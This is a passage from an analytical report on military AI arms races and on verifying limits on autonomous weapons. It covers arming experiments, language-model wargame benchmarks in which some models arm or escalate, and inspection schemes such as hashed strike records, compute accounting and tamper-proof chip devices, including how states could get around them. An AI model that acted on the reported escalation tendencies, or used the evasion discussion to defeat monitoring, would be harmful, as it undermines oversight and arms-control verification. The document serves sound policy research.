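Results from the version with a head start also fit the idea that a state with a response window, or time to respond, has less reason to act early. A player half a weapon ahead could lose the lead in a single round, and 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the gap was that small. A player one and a half weapons ahead would see the opponent's next purchase before losing the lead, and seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap at least that large. However, players chose how much to buy, so the more patient ones may just have ended up further apart.

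Talking affected arming much more than visibility did in an experiment reported by Khan (2017) in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*. The experiment tested Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a small fear of committed aggressors spreads until everyone arms. At the University of Birmingham, 160 people each played once, with 40 in each of four versions of the game. Each player privately learned whether they were aggressive (a 10 per cent chance), fairly aggressive (40 per cent) or peaceful (50 per cent), then chose between X and Y, which stood for arming and holding back.

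In one version, a peaceful player earned 14 points if both players held back, 11 for arming alone, 6 if both armed and 3 for holding back alone. In this trust dilemma, a peaceful player should hold back if the opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Without communication, 26 of the 40 players armed, so the chance of facing an opponent who held back was only 35 per cent, and peaceful players had good reason to fear that their opponents would arm. When pairs could first exchange short written messages, only 3 of 40 players armed.

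The other two versions raised a peaceful player's cost of arming by one point, which in theory should have stopped the fear from spreading. Without messages, 22 players armed, and with them, 3 did. The 22 is not significantly different, statistically, from the 26 who armed without messages at the lower cost, so the experiment offers little support for the theory of spreading fear. It was also a weak test, because even at the lower cost, a peaceful player who expected only the two more aggressive types to arm would have expected the same payoff from arming as from holding back.

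Communication also did not work as the theory describes. With Khan's mix of players, Baliga and Sjöström's arrangement of hawk and dove messages would have produced an arms race in about 48 per cent of pairs. Most of Khan's players probably just promised to hold back and kept their word. This is encouraging, but they were playing for a few pounds and had no military advisers telling them to prepare for the other side to lie.

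It is less clear whether a promise has to be binding. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a player who is growing weaker and must decide whether to accept a rising opponent's offer or fight while the odds are still good. Letting the rising player make a binding promise about the next stage reduced fighting, but by far less than theory predicts. Free-form messages and repeated play with the same partner also reduced it. The paper also cites an experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta in which payments to avoid conflict worked only when binding.

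In an older experiment, described in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) modified the prisoner's dilemma so that a player could ask to inspect the other's level of arms before the move that decided the payoffs. The other player could refuse, and in some versions players could also launch a surprise attack. Players used inspections partly to signal their intentions and partly to deceive. An inspection could show only a player's current arms, so it didn't guarantee what that player would do next. Some players attacked out of fear even when they had almost no chance of succeeding.

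Pilisuk also had some people play against a scripted opponent who either matched whatever the player had done or was conciliatory. Both scripts were "markedly effective" in moving players towards disarmament. Players seem to have responded to restraint they could observe over several moves. They were less reassured by the chance to inspect. Two governments might also show each other such restraint by repeatedly delaying deployment.

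### Wargames and language models

Wargames can use officers, diplomats and other experts, who know much more than students about how governments behave. But each game takes a lot of their time, so organisers can rarely run enough games to compare two versions statistically. Some researchers have turned to language models, which can play thousands of games in a day but do not always behave as human players do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues. Models can also get into arms races. In an earlier simulation with eight model-run nations, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models tended to build up arms and escalated in no predictable pattern.

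In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice about autonomous weapons. The benchmark has 1,535 scenarios, each written by another model to fit one of six simple games. In one scenario, the model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state with prototype drones that can kill without human confirmation. It must either commit to "verifiable limits" or deploy rapidly, while its main rival faces the same choice. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

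The scenario describes the limit as verifiable, but one possible outcome is still the worst one for the minister, in which the rival quietly accelerates while the minister's own side complies. Cobben and colleagues do not compare the scenario with an otherwise identical one without verification, so the answers cannot show whether verification made a difference.

The benchmark's results depend heavily on the model. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was best for both sides together 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. To predict a government's choice from these results, a researcher would have to decide which model resembled that government, and the benchmark provides no basis for deciding. The companies behind Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat the tests.

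Five of the 15 models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the trust dilemma, the opposite of what game theory predicts. GPT-5.2, for example, cooperated in 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 31 per cent of trust dilemmas. One possible explanation is that the prisoner's dilemma appears often in the models' training text, and they have learned to treat cooperation as the admirable answer to it.

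Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about nuclear policy, including 25 scenarios about whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement. They asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. GLM declined to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers, while ERNIE cooperated in 59 per cent. A model's five answers all matched on only 65 per cent of the arms-control questions. Llama chose the second option listed 65 per cent of the time. The study had no human answers for comparison.

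The most useful result came from a small check in which the models could reject both options, cooperating and refusing. They rejected both in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and every time they proposed cooperating on conditions. Governments usually want conditional cooperation too, but a forced choice between the two options leaves it out.

Even if a model's choice were perfectly stable, it would be weak evidence of what a government would choose. A government is made up of many people with different interests, as the American dispute over limiting missile defences showed. A model reads a few paragraphs that state the payoffs, whereas much of the real dispute is about what the payoffs are. It also doesn't risk losing soldiers or an election. Simulations are better evidence of the advice that models would give, which matters if defence ministries come to rely on it. They can also help researchers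 find confusing questions before paying human participants.

### Testing a verified limit

None of these experiments randomly assigned some participants to face a rival that was verifiably complying with a limit on military AI. The surveys varied whether a rival was arming, and the laboratory games varied communication, visibility or commitment. Testing the effect of a verified agreement would require at least four groups, all reading about the same rival and the same partly tested drones.

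| Group | What participants learn about the rival |
|---|---|
| No agreement | Nobody knows whether it will field its drones this year |
| Promise only | It has agreed to wait a year, but nobody can check |
| Verified agreement | It has agreed to wait a year, and inspectors report that it is waiting |
| Information only | There is no agreement, but equally reliable intelligence shows that it is waiting |

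If participants in the information-only group delayed their own drones as long as those with a verified agreement, knowledge of the rival's conduct would explain the delay, and better satellites might serve as well as a treaty. If the verified agreement led to longer delays, the commitment itself would be having an effect, perhaps because it makes restraint more likely to last. Each group could be split again, with half the participants told that the rival could break out within days and half that it would need a year.

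Participants should estimate the chance that the rival will deploy before they decide when to field their own drones and how many tests to finish. Comparing the estimates with the decisions would show whether an agreement failed because participants doubted the rival would comply or because they expected it to comply and deployed anyway. Researchers should also let participants spend money on weapons outside the agreement, since past limits often shifted competition to weapons they did not cover.

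A survey could do this with the public fairly cheaply. It would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as Gallup's 14 points at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a difference half that size would require nearly 800 in each group. Serving officials' decisions would be more informative, but wargames cannot recruit that many officials. If a verified agreement changed their decisions as much as messages changed those of Khan's players, however, about ten teams in each group would be enough to detect the effect.

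## Technical studies of verifying limits on military AI

A government that promises to delay its autonomous drones can reassure a rival only if the rival can verify that it is keeping its promise. This is difficult because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Armed forces would probably refuse to let inspectors read the software, and could replace it soon after the inspectors left. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own.

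Researchers had proposed few practical ways to check limits on any kind of AI by 2021, according to *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. Much of the work since has dealt with the largest AI models. A detailed proposal for weapons already existed by 2021, and it relies on checking things other than software.

### Checking drones without reading their software

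*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) outlines a treaty under which a person must select every target and order every attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. An international organisation would check compliance using some combination of the measures in the table.

| What inspectors check | What it could show | What it could expose | Timing |
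|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and numbers | How many armed drones a state has, and of what size | Where the drones are and how ready they are | Warning of a growing fleet, but not of new software |
| Tests and exercises | Whether drones find and attack targets without operators | Tactics and performance | Warning, if testing is long and visible |
| Human-control procedures | Whether a state has the consoles, staff and rules to keep people in control | How its forces make decisions, and how fast | Little warning, since a state can drop its procedures in a war |
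| Sealed records of attacks | Whether a person ordered a particular attack | Details of that attack, months later | Proof after the event |

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors could look for weapon bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann doubts those countries will give them up soon. A cap on the number of armed drones would still limit how many a state could make autonomous overnight. To support the inspections, he suggests that states exchange photographs and measurements of each type, as European states already do for tanks.

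Tests could give early warning of autonomous weapons. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect militarily important autonomous weapons to need extensive trials under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. They add that national intelligence should reveal any programme large enough to be a strategic threat.

The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument. Reinhold (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, describes armed forces that fit AI to commercial drones, sometimes with publicly available tools, and improve them on the battlefield every few weeks. That leaves outsiders little to observe before the drones are used. Watching for tests also works worst against a government that skips them, because an absence of trials could mean either that the state has kept its promise or that it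 is about to field untested drones.

Under the proposed human-control procedures, a commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator might have to take one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it. An officer who approves a program's proposals every few seconds would not meet these requirements. Inspectors could examine the consoles and watch operators train, but they would learn only how the state behaves in peacetime.

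### Following one strike from the operator to the inspector

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every strike, and an operator uses a remotely piloted drone to attack a missile launcher. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the evidence would build up in these steps:

1. The operator and the responsible commander unlock the console with personal keys that identify them.
2. The operator selects the launcher on the screen and orders the attack at 14:03:07. A recorder saves the video on the screen, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
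3. A computer converts this record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
4. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to both sides, stores the hash and the time. The state keeps the record itself.
5. The drone fires at 14:03:09. A glass box on the drone stores that time and a hash of the drone's own data. It also receives the console's code over the radio link.
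6. Inspectors collect the codes on a routine visit.
7. Months later, the inspectors ask for the record, calculate its hash again and compare the result with the code they collected.

If the two codes match, nobody has altered the record since the glass box stored its hash. The times show that the command came before the shot, and the console's code on the drone shows that the console and drone were in contact. Until the inspectors request the record, they hold only meaningless strings of characters, so anyone who stole their database would learn little. Altmann expects them to wait for months, though probably not much more than a year, until the details no longer matter to the fighting. This greatly eases the trade-off between transparency and security, but it leaves several doubts about what happened.

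A matching hash cannot show that the record was accurate when the computer sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult, and aim instead to make the evidence hard to forge. Even a genuine film of a hand on a button gives little evidence of how carefully the operator looked at the target. An operator who approved a strike every two seconds would still leave valid records, though inspectors could at least notice the pace.

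Inspectors also have to find out about strikes that a state did not record. They would need witnesses, intelligence or online footage. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human operator, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

Inspectors could choose other strikes at random. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded strikes lacked proper approval and that the records would reveal it. Examining 50 records would give inspectors about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and examining 200 would raise that to 89 per cent. But each record also shows inspectors how the state conducts an attack, so examining more of them would expose more about its operations.

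The scheme would also require a drone to hold fire if it lost contact with its operator. This makes it poorly suited to drones that use autonomy to overcome jamming or, as Reinhold notes, to operate beyond the range of a reliable radio link. A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys its recorder. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station first, but this again requires a link, and he says the rules for such weapons still need work.

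Sealed records verify the use of a weapon but not its fielding, which is their most serious limitation for pre-emptive deployment. Two rivals at peace would learn nothing from them about each other's new drones unless the records also covered exercises. In a war, proof of a violation could arrive a year later, long after the chance to respond had passed. A government that expected to win within weeks might accept being caught later. Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets, but say matters of strategic concern may need stronger ones.

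Sealed records could do more to prevent false alarms. If a drone hit the wrong target, a state with a valid record could show its rival that a person made the mistake.

Armed forces already record their remote attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. He says the system still needs development, testing and a systematic study of cheating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is a useful model for such a study because it assesses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The US National Security Commission on AI called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Without a study of cheating, Altmann's scheme is a plausible but undemonstrated answer to that objection.

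### Counting the computing behind large models

Training the largest AI models leaves much more physical evidence than updating a drone. Developers run enormous amounts of data through a model for months on specialised chips. Reinhold cites an estimate that OpenAI used 200,000 chips to train the model behind ChatGPT 5. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced of these chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centres that house them.

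Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the data centre really do the work that its operator declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the data centre also do work that the operator did not declare?
- Does the state have other data centres that it has hidden?

A party that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors answered worst, so strong answers to three are of little use if the fourth is weak.

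Inspectors can sometimes rule out a forbidden training run by accounting for a data centre's computing. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run would need 10 million. If inspectors confirm 20 million chip-hours of permitted work, give or take a million, at most 2.6 million remain, so the forbidden run could not have taken place there. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the forbidden run came to need only 2 million chip-hours, the same inspection could miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore think that limits of this kind can allow time to prepare defences but cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely.

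They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The table gives their assessment of each.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the work they have done | Existing features are probably too easy to defeat |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
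| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors estimate how much computing took place, and repeat parts of the declared work on trusted chips | Some technical problems have no solution yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A violator may use only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
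| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, with or without cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around the three technical layers of verification until engineers had made substantial progress. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in relevant security technologies made by Intel and AMD. If the security features in existing chips could not be fixed, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and network taps would avoid some of this expense because technicians could attach them to chips already in use.

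The verification layers that rely on people could start soonest. Developing a leading model has taken a large staff, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this source of evidence will shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view of the timing in late 2024. They thought that inspectors could begin counting chips in declared data centres immediately if governments let them in, but that chips able to securely report their own location were at least two years away. A separate security device might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and attach to existing chips. They concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before they could be used. All these estimates assume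 that the work is funded.

They also argue that access can often substitute for technology. For example, inspectors could make sure chips have fast connections only within groups of 128 and very slow connections outside them. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and keep watch on the site, but not see any code.

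These methods are hard to apply to the software inside a drone. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and note that much smaller AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. The computing needed to train a model that recognises vehicles could fall within the margin of error for a large data centre, or a developer could train the model somewhere that inspectors never visit. To detect such training, inspectors would have to monitor small computer clusters and even consumer hardware, which would be far more intrusive.

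These methods are better suited to the general-purpose models that armed forces are adopting for planning and analysis. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible rule against training the largest models for military purposes, which inspectors might check by looking for weapons data in the training material. But a model without military specialisation can still help to plan an attack, and inspectors who had verified its training would not know what an army was using it for.

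### Hardware that reports and hardware that blocks

Inspectors would have less to do if AI hardware enforced the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The device could either report what the chip had done, leaving governments to respond to a violation, or block forbidden work from running.

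Aarne and Petrie argue that the first state to break the agreement would probably gain a smaller advantage if chips reported forbidden work than if they blocked it. When a state's chips report that it has stopped complying, its rival can abandon the limits the same day. With blocking, a state that has secretly found a way round the block can get ahead while its rival's chips are still locked.

They illustrate this with a simple model, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Breaking the agreement first does not pay if

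W(1 − c)d < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and d is the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as d is below 74 per cent. With reporting hardware and a fast response, d might be close to 50 per cent, so cheating would be worth only about 0.68. If blocking hardware left the rival stuck for long enough to raise d to 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.08.

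The result depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the agreement would be stable only while d was below 61 per cent. Reporting hardware, at 50 per cent, would still fall below that threshold, but by a much smaller margin.

A drawback of reporting is that every state would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement failed, all of them could start racing at full speed. Hardware that blocks violations would therefore be better if a violator could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie consider this implausible for the development of AI models at present. It is more plausible for weapons, since a surprise attack by thousands of drones might be over in a few hours. A blocking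 device in each drone would give other states more time to respond, because the owner would have to defeat or replace the devices before breaking the rule.

Nobody yet knows how to build such a device for weapons, and Aarne and Petrie call the idea speculative. Engineers would have to translate a phrase like "human control" into a test that a chip can perform. They would also have to stop the owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip in wartime, and let the rival check the installation without learning how the rest of the drone works. It is hard for a chip to detect whether it is flying a drone, and harder still to detect whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

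Rivals would also need to trust the devices, since each might suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, and letting the chip run only when both agree. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. Examining one in every thousand, chosen at random, would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting supply-chain sabotage that compromised 1,000 devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it compromised 100.

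### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better technology may not make governments more willing to accept inspection. Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China each declare their largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without having to stop any. Both would gain some warning of a surprise. He draws three lessons from the history of arms control about how even this bargain could fail.

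Verifying limits on military AI involves a transparency–security trade-off. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might need to know how many chips a state has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same information would reveal how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which sites do military work.

Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. An AI system that finds forbidden training runs could also infer a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking reports, especially when it combines them with satellite images and hiring records. A government that hands over data today has to consider what a rival's future systems might find in it.

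Finally, how much doubt a government should tolerate is a political judgement, as it was in the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections.

Daley's central argument is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying provides less data, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which revives the first state's fear of spying.

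Daley's main remedy is what he calls "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what information left its territory. Gubrud and Altmann's hashes nearly meet this standard until inspectors request the underlying record. Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could meet it for large-scale computing against a hostile state.

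He also distinguishes a warning from information. Inspectors who discover a forbidden model after its developers have finished and copied it have only information, because nobody can undo the training. Monitoring a training run that takes months could give a warning. With drone software, the time available for a warning may be no longer than it takes to install an update.

Fujimoto and Benz see a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards, such as the neutron counts that distinguished one Soviet missile from another. No comparable method exists for detecting harmful behaviour by AI before it happens. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its results by breaking it down into parts people can understand, but their methods cannot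 yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

This contrast is convincing for the behaviour of an AI system but less so for its surroundings, because inspectors can count chips, measure electricity and time the gap between a command and a shot. These measurements are narrow, as the neutron counts were, but the neutron counts established the fact that the missile treaty depended on. None of the AI measurements can confirm in advance that a drone will wait for a person's command before firing.

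A practical response is to base limits on things inspectors can measure. Lamberth and Scharre think that a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that verified bans on some uses are possible. Reinhold, who writes about assessing new technologies rather than about treaties, favours studying chips because their properties are measurable and their progress is fairly visible. He also wants analysts to examine source code, hardware constraints and data, and to update their conclusions as quickly as the technology changes. Negotiators could likewise build regular revisions into an agreement. But chips are a poor measure of small drones, though they are a good measure of large models, and source code is what armed forces are least likely to show a rival.

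Rivals could begin joint tests of verification methods before they agree on any limit. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, which later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies measure what each method detects and what information it leaks. Altmann suggests that states could also use sealed attack records as a confidence-building measure without a treaty, while a trusted intermediary holds the hashes. Two rivals might start by fitting recorders to a few drones in military exercises. This would give them some evidence in peacetime, although either could still test autonomous drones elsewhere.

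## What governments have done about military AI so far

Limits on military AI are still proposals, and so are most methods for verifying them. Governments have so far produced declarations, summits and talks, while their armed forces have put more AI into service. This record is the only direct evidence of how states behave with this technology, starting with whether they are racing at all.

### Whether there is a race

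Whether countries are in a military AI arms race depends partly on the definition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term for comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of each other. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year, and Wallace looked for growth above 10 per cent. Military AI did not come close to that threshold. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

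AI spending was so small that it could hardly have met the definition, however fierce the competition. Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent would have required AI spending to increase eightfold in one year, a rise of $35 billion.

Scharre has since described the rivalry differently. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that AI made up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget and argued that the United States and China are competing over adoption. He said that working out how to use a technology matters most in a military revolution, more than getting it first or having the best version. If he is right, a government may gain less than it expects from fielding half-tested drones a year early. But armies learn to use a weapon largely by using it, so competition over adoption can also push governments to deploy quickly.

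American budget requests have grown enough to weaken the argument from spending. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, and for more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in 2027, out of a total request of about $1.5 trillion. The money would buy aircraft, boats and munitions as well as software, and Congress does not have to grant it. China's official military budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, but outsiders can see it only in the American figures because China publishes no figure for AI.

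People still choose most battlefield targets. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine's front had tens of thousands of drones, but operators controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not work together. But in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. According to the Associated Press, activists said in November 2026 that armed forces had used such drones in a few places but not yet widely.

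Targeting software has spread further. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of *Guardian* reporting, says Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of that war and reportedly aim to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour.

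Little of this deployment looks pre-emptive. Russia and Ukraine are responding to jamming that their drones face every day, rather than to guesses about what the other side might field. Israel's opponents in Gaza had no comparable targeting software, so fear of a rival's AI cannot explain why Israel used its own. Armies adopt these systems because they are useful in the wars they are fighting, and an agreement between great powers would not remove that motive.

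Officials sometimes name a rival as a reason to hurry. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, so a Chinese promise to delay autonomous drones would not have removed the reason for it. The Pentagon reportedly had only hundreds of the systems by the deadline, which supports Scharre's view that adoption is the hard part.

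In February 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, came closer to the reasoning behind pre-emptive deployment when he said that Russia and China were moving very fast and that this made it more urgent to develop military AI. He thought it made work on responsible use more urgent too. None of these officials said that a ministry had cut tests because of a rival, and they were speaking in public, where a foreign threat helps to justify a budget. Their statements show that fear of rivals is part of the argument for speed, but not how much faster governments move because of it.

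### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. The main opportunity to start them was the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. A group led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

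Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference agreed with them that existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it said talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

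Russia also resisted through procedure. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that it blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the rights of observers. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russian delegation was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one. China risked little by doing so, since Russia was likely to block a protocol anyway. China has also very narrowly defined the weapons it would ban. In a 2018 paper, it listed several features such a weapon must have, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so banning it would change little.

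The position of some European states is unclear. France and Germany joined the October call for a mandate, but the *Guardian* later listed both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the states that resisted a binding law. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate a treaty without promising to accept the result.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft mandate through the conference. Løvold writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the successive wordings clearly show how the text became weaker.

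| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, later weakened to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
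| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the binding protocol. But any of the convention's 128 parties could block a decision, so the majority kept making concessions to the states that wanted the least. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

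The conference adopted the final wording shortly before 5 am on 21 November. A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Russia or the United States could block a binding version then too. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that Guterres had hoped for more.

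Campaigners' counts of support need careful reading. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the conference, and Jurist explains that it includes states that were only open to negotiating. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports the same campaign's worldwide count of 130 supporters, with about a dozen states opposed. The 130 supporters outnumber the convention's entire membership, so some must have no vote in Geneva. The opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons matter far more to their rivals than most supporters' weapons do.

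The conference did nothing to reassure governments that fear a rival's drones. Its members argued over legal force and timing, and the drafts Løvold quotes do not mention inspections. Even a binding protocol might have lacked inspections, as the one on blinding lasers does. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. That could be faster, as it was for the campaign against landmines, but the countries whose restraint would most reassure others would probably not join.

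### Declarations and summits

More governments have accepted commitments that are not legally binding. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits the same year. China and the United States have also made statements to each other.

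| Step | Who joined | What others can check | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, but not Russia or China | Only what each state chooses to publish | None shown |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Only what each state chooses to publish | None shown |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US but not China | Only what each state chooses to publish | None shown |
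| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, but not the US or China | Only what each state chooses to publish | None shown |
| Statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | The US and China | Nothing | None shown, and perhaps none needed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | Whether the other side attends and answers | Too early to tell |

The Political Declaration directly addresses the problem of inadequately tested drones. States that endorse it say they will test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not have to report on their compliance or admit inspectors.

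The United States drafted these commitments, but less than three years later, under a new administration, its Department of War was treating testing as an obstacle to remove. This suggests that the declaration was not guiding American conduct. The declaration could also give a rival little reassurance, since a change of government was enough to reverse the policy behind it.

Support for the REAIM documents has fallen. About 60 states endorsed the documents from The Hague and Seoul, but only 35 endorsed the one from A Coruña, and by then neither of the two leading AI powers was among them. Brekelmans said at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The summits may still help officials agree on terms and learn how others test their systems, but there is no evidence that they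 have led any state to delay deploying a system.

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so the statement required almost no change by the measure that Downs and colleagues proposed. The statement also covers only the final decision. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that was meant to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. KGB officers had an incentive to send reports, so they filled the system with worthless ones. A modern equivalent could mislead a leader who kept full control of the decision, and nobody could test its accuracy in advance because there are no real attacks of this kind to test it on.

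### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

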